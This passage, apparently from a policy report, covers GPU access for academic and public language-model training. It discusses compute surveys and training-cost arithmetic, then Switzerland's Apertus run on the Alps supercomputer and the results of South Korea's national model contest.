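A university that owns its cluster can set its own rules and doesn't have to wait for a national panel. UT Austin, which hosts the Texas Advanced Computing Center, is at the top of the range. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* says the university will have more than 5,000 GPUs, with over 1,000 reserved for its own staff and students. The reserved GPUs are for work that needs hundreds at once, which is hardest for most shared clusters to provide. The 5,000 figure probably includes national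 machines on the campus, such as Vista, so it can't simply be added to NAIRR's total.

Institutions that own chips may still use them poorly. On the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues monitored, only 29% of the GPUs' computing capacity was active on average, even though users were waiting for days. The scheduler gave each job exclusive use of its chips, and half of the jobs kept less than 5% of the chip's processor blocks busy. Only about a fifth of the run times that users requested were within a factor of two of the actual time, which makes it hard for software to plan the queue.

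Letting two or three small jobs share a chip could free a lot of capacity without new hardware. The gain would be smaller than one might expect from the 29% figure, because one job can run out of memory and disrupt the others. Ten days at one university are also a small sample. But a university planning to double its cluster would be wise to measure its own utilisation first.

Chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61% of the campus GPU time in this study, and computer scientists 5%, so a large university cluster is not necessarily a large resource for language models. Use can also be very uneven between individuals. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found that one of 682 active users at the University of New South Wales ran 19% of all jobs. Some Australian universities give priority to researchers who contribute money to the machine. This helps pay for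 it, but moves researchers without grants down the queue.

Universities that can't afford a useful cluster alone can share one. In New York, the leading universities get their computing through the Empire AI consortium. Pennsylvania's seven R1 universities have joined the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center in a similar venture, according to the center's *PSC Joins with Pennsylvania's Seven R1 Universities & Commonwealth Leaders*. Utah's legislature approved $15 million for a machine that the University of Utah will manage for the whole state, according to the university's *State-backed AI supercomputer set to expand research capacity across Utah this summer*. Sharing lets one member use the chips while another analyses its results. The members also have to ration time on the machine, because each has helped pay for it and most will want it before the same conference deadlines.

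The University of Cape Town's shared facility will face this problem with much less money. CNAS reports that the university has not disclosed how many accelerators the facility will have or published detailed rules for allocating and pricing them. The grant for it is about $4.2 million, and Khandelwal and colleagues priced a server with eight H100s at $250,000 in 2024. At that price, the whole grant would buy about 130 chips, fewer than one for every two of the 300 users the university hopes to have by the third year. Spending on storage and networks will reduce that number further.

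A facility of this size could still be valuable for fine-tuning open-weight models and for teaching. The university has not published its rules for allocating time on the machine. If it divides the time equally, nobody will be able to run a large job, but if it favours large jobs, a few groups could take most of the time.

### How many chips academic researchers have

The best-known survey of academic access dates from April 2024, when Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what GPUs they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could get four GPUs for days at a time. Some could keep four for weeks, or use 8–16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips, and 41% could not run one job across several servers.

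Few could make up the difference by renting, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. By the paper's calculation, a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. The purchase price excludes electricity and staff, but the gap is wide enough to explain why universities with steady demand prefer to own their machines.

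These percentages are rough. The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and about 60% were PhD students. People who are short of chips may also have been more likely to respond. Access also varied hugely between respondents. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was awaiting a national system that turned out to have 10,000 H100s.

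The same paper tested what researchers could pretrain with such hardware. The authors timed a few training steps in nearly 3,000 configurations and extrapolated to the full run. These are their best times for the Pythia family:

| Model size (parameters) | Four A100s (days) | Eight H100s (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 |
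| 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 |

Using the best software settings instead of the standard ones cut the estimated time to train the one-billion-parameter model on four A100s from 41 days to 18, or 72 GPU-days. The original developers had used 192 GPU-days (64 GPUs for three days). An actual run could take longer than estimated because of overheads and failures.

A determined university group could therefore pretrain a small model and study how it learns, but could not build anything close to a leading chatbot this way. At 40% utilisation, four H100s would take about 125 years to train Llama 3 70B, even if the model fitted into their memory. Most respondents used their chips to fine-tune or run existing models or to train small ones. Only 17% pretrained language models or similar systems, all with under a billion parameters.

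Later studies of published papers also put typical use at about four chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022–2024 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. It also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

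Papers are an unreliable record of how many GPUs researchers used. Only 17% of the papers Hao and colleagues collected gave the number. Among authors whose own accounts could be compared with their papers, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Some had left experiments out of the final paper, and others had used several set-ups but reported only the one used for the most experiments. The research for a typical paper probably used more computing power in total than the published figures suggest.

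### Do more chips lead to better research?

Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations. The link was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for their total speed. They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference and the only one in their sample that releases rejected papers. Rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups overlapped so much that a paper's GPU count would be little help in predicting whether it was accepted.

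In a larger study from August 2026, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that gave both the type and number of GPUs, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's rated 16-bit speed. The median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, the rated speed of four A100s.

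Computing power was far more concentrated among papers than citations or awards were. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84–90% of the total, but received 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year and venue, adjusting for team size and the number of institutions. Papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations (95% confidence interval 1.3–5.8). With a different way of ranking citations, the difference was only 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

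The effect looks much larger when measured by expected citations, which were 61% higher with ten times the computing power in the same data. A few papers with thousands of citations can raise the average without moving most papers far in the ranking. Extra chips may slightly raise the chance of a very influential paper while making little difference to a typical one.

Neither study can show that the chips caused the citations. Successful groups get more chips, so the citations could have led to the chips instead. NAIRR's reviewers, for example, consider a team's experience when allocating GPU-hours. Companies and famous universities have more hardware, but also well-known authors whose papers would attract attention anyway. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and other background, using a slightly smaller sample, the estimated gain fell from 3.1 points to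 2.7. They could not adjust for some factors, such as how promising the idea was at the start.

Other problems could hide a real benefit. Both studies measure reported hardware, and Chen and colleagues' data don't distinguish between using eight GPUs for an afternoon and using them for three months. Such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. More importantly, both studies cover only finished papers, so they miss experiments that groups abandoned because they couldn't get, say, 100 chips. Shortages probably do the most harm by preventing this kind of work.

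The two results are compatible. Hao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found a positive link between computing power and citations, but adding computing power to Chen and colleagues' main model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citations between papers. This is good evidence against judging research by the size of its cluster, but much weaker evidence against buying chips for universities, because it doesn't show what researchers would have done with more.

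A public programme such as NAIRR or EuroHPC could measure what a grant of GPU-hours adds by using a lottery to choose among borderline proposals. Many proposals must fall close to the line between acceptance and rejection, where reviewers have no strong reason to prefer one to another. The programme would then follow both the accepted and rejected teams for a few years, including projects that never led to a paper. The lottery would use no extra chips, and the rejected teams would be no worse off than they are now.

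## How much computing power a language model needs

A million GPU-hours is far more than most university groups ever receive, but it would cover less than a quarter of the Llama 3 70B training run. Before a team asks for chips, it needs an estimate of how many operations its own model will take. The standard estimate for pretraining is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

### Where the 6 comes from

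*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how models improve with size and data, used this estimate. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for programming, gives a simple derivation. The model produces its prediction in a "forward pass". For every token, it multiplies an input by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter.

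Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to reduce the error. The software calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the inputs to each layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computing as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, making 6 in total. A finished model needs only the forward pass, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

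The formula uses *active* parameters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts". They contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A.X K1, a model from the Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of almost 16.

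The estimate omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The *CWM* formula implies that attention would add roughly 5% to the estimate for a model with A.X K1's dimensions trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens, but more than 40% at 32,000 tokens. Researchers also differ on whether to count the tables that convert words into numbers and back. The choice changes A.X K1's total by about 3%. It matters more for small models, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows that it can distort forecasts of large training runs based on small test runs.

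These differences are minor for most planning purposes. The European Commission's guidelines on its AI law give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The Commission puts the model's training compute at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

With a fixed amount of computing power, a team that doubles a model's parameters has to halve the number of training tokens (*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024). DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study is the usual source for the rule that about 20 tokens per parameter give the best model for a given amount of training compute. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A.X K1 was trained on about 300 tokens per active parameter.

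### A worked example: A.X K1

Dividing the total by the speed of the machine gives the length of the run:

days = training FLOP ÷ (chips × rated FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If the length of a run is known, the same equation gives the utilisation.

SK Telecom built A.X K1 for South Korea's national model contest and published enough detail to check the calculation. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives approximately 10 trillion training tokens and about 73 days of pretraining on Nvidia H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. The company started with 1,024 chips and expanded to 1,536 "after several days". Assuming that this took a week:

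- Training compute was 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion = 1.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The chips worked for 1,024 × 7 + 1,536 × 66 ≈ 108,500 GPU-days, or 2.6 million GPU-hours.
- At their full 16-bit speed, they could have performed 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.
- Utilisation was therefore 1.98 ÷ 9.3, or about 21%.

SK Telecom's utilisation was close to the 20% average that Nvidia's engineers found on their own clusters. The company did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' rated speed is twice as high. Its utilisation was only about 11% when measured against that higher speed.

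The report's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its three pretraining stages add up to 9.26 trillion tokens, which would lower the total to 1.83 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the utilisation to 20%. The original plan was to use 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP by running 1,024 chips for 75 days at 39% utilisation. By the standard formula, that would have been enough for almost 13 trillion tokens.

SK Telecom also measured the speed of its software on 512 chips. Each chip performed 95 trillion FLOP per second at first and 302 trillion after several improvements. The average over the training run works out at about 211 trillion per chip. It was probably lower than the best measurement because some improvements came after the run had started and the 73 days include any interruptions.

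The total is therefore soundly estimated at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the chips' exact utilisation is uncertain. CNAS lists the same chips and training time, but its entry cites the technical report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### What 4, 500 and 5,000 chips can train

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical users, each with H100s for 90 days. It assumes 30% utilisation, which is higher than A.X K1 achieved but below the 40% that a well-run cluster reaches. At 20% utilisation, the totals would be a third lower.

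| User | Training FLOP in 90 days | Could pretrain | Could only fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with 4 chips | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 1 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens | Open-weight models of 7–14 billion parameters |
| University with 500 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | Llama 3 70B |
| National machine with 5,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 100 billion active parameters on 19 trillion tokens | Llama 3.1 405B |

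No model the laboratory pretrained would compete with free models of the same size, so fine-tuning is much more promising. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, into smaller open-weight ones. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over three days on four H100s. The resulting model scored 59% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

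The university could train a respectable small model in under two months, but only by giving one team all 500 chips, which is hard to justify when hundreds of other researchers are waiting. Pretraining Llama 3 70B on the same chips would take 16 months, while fine-tuning it on 4 billion tokens would take about three hours.

Newer chips change these limits. A.X K1's successor, A.X K2, also has 33 billion active parameters, and SK Telecom pretrained it on 8.2 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 500 H100s more than four months at 30% utilisation. At the hourly price implied by the Korean government's valuation of its chips, the run would have cost about 7.8 billion won, or $5.4 million.

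The national machine could repeat A.X K1's pretraining in 15 days and Llama 3 70B's in seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed investors in American AI companies in early 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which this machine could perform in about a month. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, would take more than nine months. A full three-month run would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that level, EU law imposes extra duties on developers because of "systemic risk", according to PPC Land.

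According to CNAS, most governments with model projects choose fine-tuning, which costs a fraction of what pretraining does. Fine-tuning is usually the sensible choice for building a useful assistant in the national language, even with 500 chips.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful pretraining run. A budget based on it alone will be too small, mainly because developers spend most of their research computing on other things. They test ideas at small scale, generate training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went into the final training of released models at three companies:

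| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP for each released model and converted it into dollars, assuming 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. The results are rough, partly because a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Without that family of models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs would fall to about 12%. The shares also compare spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

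At these rates, a developer pays for four to ten times as much computing as its final runs need. If the university with 500 chips kept a fifth of its chip time for the final run, it could train its 8-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

A national team might need fewer experiments if it copies published methods. SK Telecom, for example, took much of A.X K1's design from earlier open models and tested changes on a version with 20 billion parameters. But the evidence that copying saves much is weak. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

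The compute used for a developer's final training run can fall while its total research spending rises. Epoch AI believes OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but projected that the company's annual spending on research computing would grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Comparing a country's cluster only with the published size of a rival's final training run can therefore make the country look much closer to that rival than it is.

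Reinforcement learning after pretraining also needs a lot of computing power. The model has to write out many attempts at each task, which uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so even specialists can only guess at how much computing power it needs. Reflection AI's Beam needed seven million GPU-hours for this stage. That would take up 65% of the three months on the national machine, even if the machine's H100s were as fast as the newer chips used for Beam.

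A developer with enough computing power for a training run may still lack the memory for it. SK Telecom stored 12 bytes for every parameter of A.X K1, covering the parameter itself, a measure of how changing it would affect the model's error, and two running averages used to adjust it. All 519 billion parameters, including those inactive for a given token, took up 6.2 terabytes, which would fill about 45 H200s before the model had processed any text. By the same calculation, four H100s have enough memory for full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model, but not a 32-billion-parameter one. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters avoid this limit.

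Slow connections between chips nearly upset SK Telecom's training schedule. Its software first spread the model's experts over groups of 32 chips, but the rented cloud network could not carry the traffic efficiently. Reducing the groups to eight chips, along with another change to how the model was divided, raised the speed from 95 trillion to 261 trillion FLOP per second per chip. At the higher speed, training on 1,536 chips would take 57 days instead of 157. This was still slower than planned, so the company added 512 chips. A university with a fixed allocation would have had to train on less text instead.

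Preparing the data also takes computing time, though usually much less. SK Telecom used AI models to extract text from PDFs, grade documents by quality and write synthetic training material. Generating 2 trillion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.4% of A.X K1's pretraining. For A.X K2, the company had 16.2 trillion tokens available but only enough computing power to train on about half of them, so computing power limited the model more than the supply of text did. This may not be true for a language with much less written material than Korean.

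Once people start using a model, running it can take more computing power than training it. A.X K1 needs about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. If ten million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would use as many FLOP in 300 days as pretraining did. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a ministry plans a public chatbot but budgets only for training, few citizens will be able to use it.

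### Do efficiency gains make scarcity irrelevant?

If AI keeps getting cheaper, a government short of chips might do better to wait. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

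The 13-fold annual fall is in the cost of running models, so a government can't assume that a training run will become 13 times cheaper with each year it waits. The figure also includes changes in profit margins, since a company can charge extra while it is the only one offering a new level of performance. The fall starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a fall of 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

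Training has become more efficient too. A.X K2 used about 18% fewer FLOP in pretraining than A.X K1, and SK Telecom reports that it scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The company credits better data, but it also changed the later stages of training, which probably account for some of the gain. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how much pretraining alone improved.

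For a government with a fixed goal, these gains reduce the need for scarce chips. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, then after about a year and a half the university with 500 H100s could match Llama 3 70B with a three-month training run, without buying more chips. It might not need to train a model at all, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

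More efficient training methods do not by themselves help a laboratory catch up with the leading companies, because those companies can use them too. If a new method makes everybody's training three times as efficient, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips still has a tenth of its rival's effective computing power. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with less compute can invent better methods faster than their richer rivals, since testing ideas also takes chips. Laboratories with less compute benefit from copying methods developed elsewhere, but the leaders can copy them as well.

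Training on the outputs of a stronger model, often called distillation, is more promising. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities by a factor of several, though probably not ten. Narrow skills transfer more easily. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with 97% for the original, but 34% on GPQA, compared with 72%. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which its owner can withhold.

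Meanwhile, the leading AI companies keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A national machine with 5,000 H100s would have fallen from 5% of OpenAI's capacity to 0.3% in those two years, even though it could train better models than when it opened. It would have needed about 85,000 to stay at 5%. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that spending on computing was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

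Falling costs have not made chips easy to buy. Memory manufacturers sold out in 2026, during the price decline that Roodman and Bye describe. Cheaper AI attracts more users and makes new uses worthwhile, so total demand for chips can rise even as each answer needs less computing.

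## Language models trained from scratch on public or state-funded chips

A from-scratch model is one that its developers pretrain from random starting values rather than from another model's parameters. Several universities and companies have trained such models on chips that a government owned or helped pay for. The models vary widely in quality, and computing power explains less of this variation than one might expect. The two best-documented cases are Switzerland, where researchers used a supercomputer that the state already owned, and South Korea, where the government supplied chips to competing teams.

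### How Switzerland trained Apertus

Apertus is a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released them with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025. The models are fully open, meaning the team published the code, data preparation and intermediate versions as well as the finished parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the main account of the models, credits about 100 people.

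They trained it on Alps, a machine in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. Alps also serves weather forecasters and other scientists. CSCS set aside about 1,500 four-chip servers for AI work and could reassign more from other groups when a deadline approached.

The larger model learned from 15 trillion tokens, on 2,048 chips at some stages and 4,096 at others. The team estimates its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% more than the standard formula gives. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, but this figure leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The difference matters for anybody planning a similar run:

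- In 6 million hours at their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation was therefore about 32% while training was running.
- With overheads included, the team expects that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Utilisation over the whole period would be 21%.

The lower figure is almost the same as SK Telecom's figure for A.X K1 and the average on Nvidia's own clusters. The 8.8 million GPU-hours would cost $13–27 million at the $1.50–3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu assume. The team estimates electricity use at 5 gigawatt-hours.

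CSCS devoted over 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and research on more specialised models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The main training run accounted for up to 60% of those hours, whereas main runs accounted for 10–23% of research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied. The difference may be partly because the Swiss team tested its design with little computing, on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Its changes made training those models 30–40% more efficient. The 10 million hours may also exclude some earlier experiments.

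### What went wrong on Alps

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, by the centre's engineers (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), describes months of faults after the chips were in place. Several appeared only when thousands of chips worked on one job.

Preparing the data caused problems before training began. To respect website owners' wishes, researchers checked which sites had opted out of AI crawling. They sent so many requests that internet providers received alerts resembling those for a cyberattack, and CSCS risked having its addresses blocked, which would have affected all its other users. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 server-hours, but it slowed the shared storage for other scientists.

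Once training started, its speed fluctuated badly, partly because the chips were reading 63 terabytes of text from hard disks that they shared with unrelated projects. The engineers moved the data to faster flash storage. An Nvidia driver feature also contributed to the problem. It automatically moved data between the GH200's two kinds of memory and kept interrupting the processor, so CSCS switched the feature off until Nvidia had fixed it.

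Other faults crashed the run altogether:

- A defect in Nvidia's compiler, which prepares code for the chip, occasionally stopped a program from starting. With thousands of chips starting together, at least one was almost certain to hit it.
- A bug in the Linux operating system brought down servers during long jobs. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for Alps still contained it.
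- Linux sometimes filled the GPU's memory with copies of files, leaving too little room for the model. The engineers cleared these copies before each job and rejected any server with less than 90% of its GPU memory free.

The network also slowed down as the job grew. CSCS and its suppliers traced one delay to control messages stuck behind ordinary traffic, and changed the network software to give those messages their own channel. After this and other adjustments, each chip in a group of 4,096 ran at about 80% of the speed it had reached in a group of 32.

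Hardware still failed every few hours. To limit the work lost, the software saved the model's state every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. CSCS also reserved a separate queue for the project, kept spare servers in it and let jobs run for 48 hours. Each job queued its successor, so training could continue without a new application for time.

CSCS could make these changes because it ran the machine. A research group with an ordinary allocation can't patch the operating system or reserve its own queue. SK Telecom rented its cloud and had to work around the slow network instead. CSCS also had help from engineers at Nvidia and at HPE, which built Alps, and some of them co-wrote the paper. A country that buys a similar machine without such a team would probably wait longer for its first model.

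### How good is Apertus?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the fine-tuned version of Apertus against other models, including OLMo 2, which is also fully open and comes from the Allen Institute for AI in the US. The others included Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, open-weight models whose developers did not release their training data.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
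|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

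Apertus does well among fully open models in languages other than English, which was one of its main aims. But Llama 3.3 beat it on every test in the table, including the one about Switzerland. The technical report lists possible Swiss data sources that the team did not use in pretraining, so a later version might do better on Swiss topics.

Before fine-tuning, Apertus 70B scored 65.2% on MMLU and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 75.9%. A shortage of chips can't explain this gap, because Meta trained a slightly earlier model, Llama 3 70B, with slightly less computing power than Apertus 70B used. The two models have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens.

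The training text is a more likely cause. The Swiss team left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies collected in earlier years. It also took about 40% of its text from languages other than English, and covered 1,811 languages. Including so many languages probably reduced the model's knowledge in English, but Llama was also about 12 points ahead on the multilingual version of the test. The team also used a training method that stops the model from memorising passages word for word, but the team's tests suggest that this did little harm to performance.

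Later training accounts for more of the difference in mathematics and programming. Unlike Apertus, most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The smaller Apertus came surprisingly close to the larger one. It scored 60.9% on MMLU after fine-tuning, and it averaged 58.6% on cultural knowledge, compared with 61.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Pretraining it took about a ninth of the computing power, and a university with 500 H100s could do it in about 90 days. For translation or questions about local culture, a public body might get most of the benefit from the smaller model and use the remaining chips for something else.

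### Who uses Apertus, and its successor

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) cites the project's community lead, who counts over four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions in the first year. Downloads are a weak measure of use because automated systems can fetch the same model many times, so the deployments are better evidence. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. AI Singapore adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it could inspect the training data.

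Other users were disappointed, and some called the first version "unusable" within weeks of its release. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a search tool for residents' questions but had not used it for any client a year later. Liip complained mainly that the documents supplied did not always support the model's answers. One mistake, however, came from the search software, which had given the model an outdated population figure for Zurich.

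The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The team trained the existing models further, on 2 trillion more tokens for the larger one and 4 trillion for the smaller, according to swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*. For the larger model, this took about an eighth as much compute as the original training. The new version accepts images and audio, can reason before it answers and handles passages four times as long as before. Liip found its answers more useful than the previous version's but still behind those of commercial models.

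A team that has trained one model can improve it at modest cost, as long as its engineers stay and it gets more chip time. This may be the most practical lesson from Switzerland for other public programmes. The roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. But the project already uses a large share of the country's public computing power, and its community lead acknowledges that this is controversial.

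### How South Korea's contest works

South Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. The science ministry planned to supply chips to several teams, test their models in stages and eliminate the weakest. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

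The ministry chose five teams at first. In January 2026 it eliminated two, led by Naver Cloud and the AI subsidiary of the games company NC, amid a dispute over how original the models were. It then changed its rules to admit another team, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. Critics objected that the government was changing the contest while it was running.

Each team had about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026, or 3.4 million GPU-hours over the six months. Since a B200 is rated at more than twice the speed of the GH200's GPU, one Korean team's allocation provided roughly as much computing power as the main Apertus run used. SK Telecom's pretraining of A.X K2 took about 860,000 B200-hours, a quarter of such an allocation, leaving the rest available for experiments and later training.

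In August the ministry announced the results of the second stage, which Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, sets out. One part of the assessment was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests into a single score:

| Team | Model | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
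| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the US and China.

The teams' scores varied widely despite similar public support. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Motif joined months after the others and some teams may have had more chips of their own, but it suggests that the number of government chips didn't decide the ranking. Model size didn't decide it either. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters in total, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. LG also made its model much larger, and said that the improvement might look modest because this stage was a technical test on the way to a better model.

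### Why the top scorer lost

The index accounted for only 25 of the 100 marks. The ministry published the best and average score for each part two days after the result, and 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives them:

| Part of the assessment | Maximum | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| Tests by Korea's National Information Society Agency | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
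| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

The ministry appears to have divided the index by four to convert it into marks, which would make Motif's 16-point lead over LG worth about four marks. Motif said it had the lowest total, so it must have lost more than four marks to LG in the rest of the assessment. 안 (2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* that the gap between first and fourth place was 5.0 marks in the user scores and 2.4 in the expert scores, so a loss of that size was quite possible.

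Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had excellent technology but did somewhat worse on usability and practical application. The other teams had clearer routes to users. SK Telecom had already put its models into large commercial services, and Upstage was working with the internet portal Daum and with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. Upstage advanced without coming first in any part of the assessment.

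Motif filed a formal objection on 27 August. It asked for the detailed scores and a reassessment, but said it was not trying to get back into the contest, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). It questioned the formula that had reduced its lead to four marks, and asked whether the user tests had hidden the companies' names. *모티프테크놀로지스, 독파모 2차 평가에 이의제기···"기준·결과 공개해야* (유, 2026) reports that Motif also wanted the ministry to rethink the next round.

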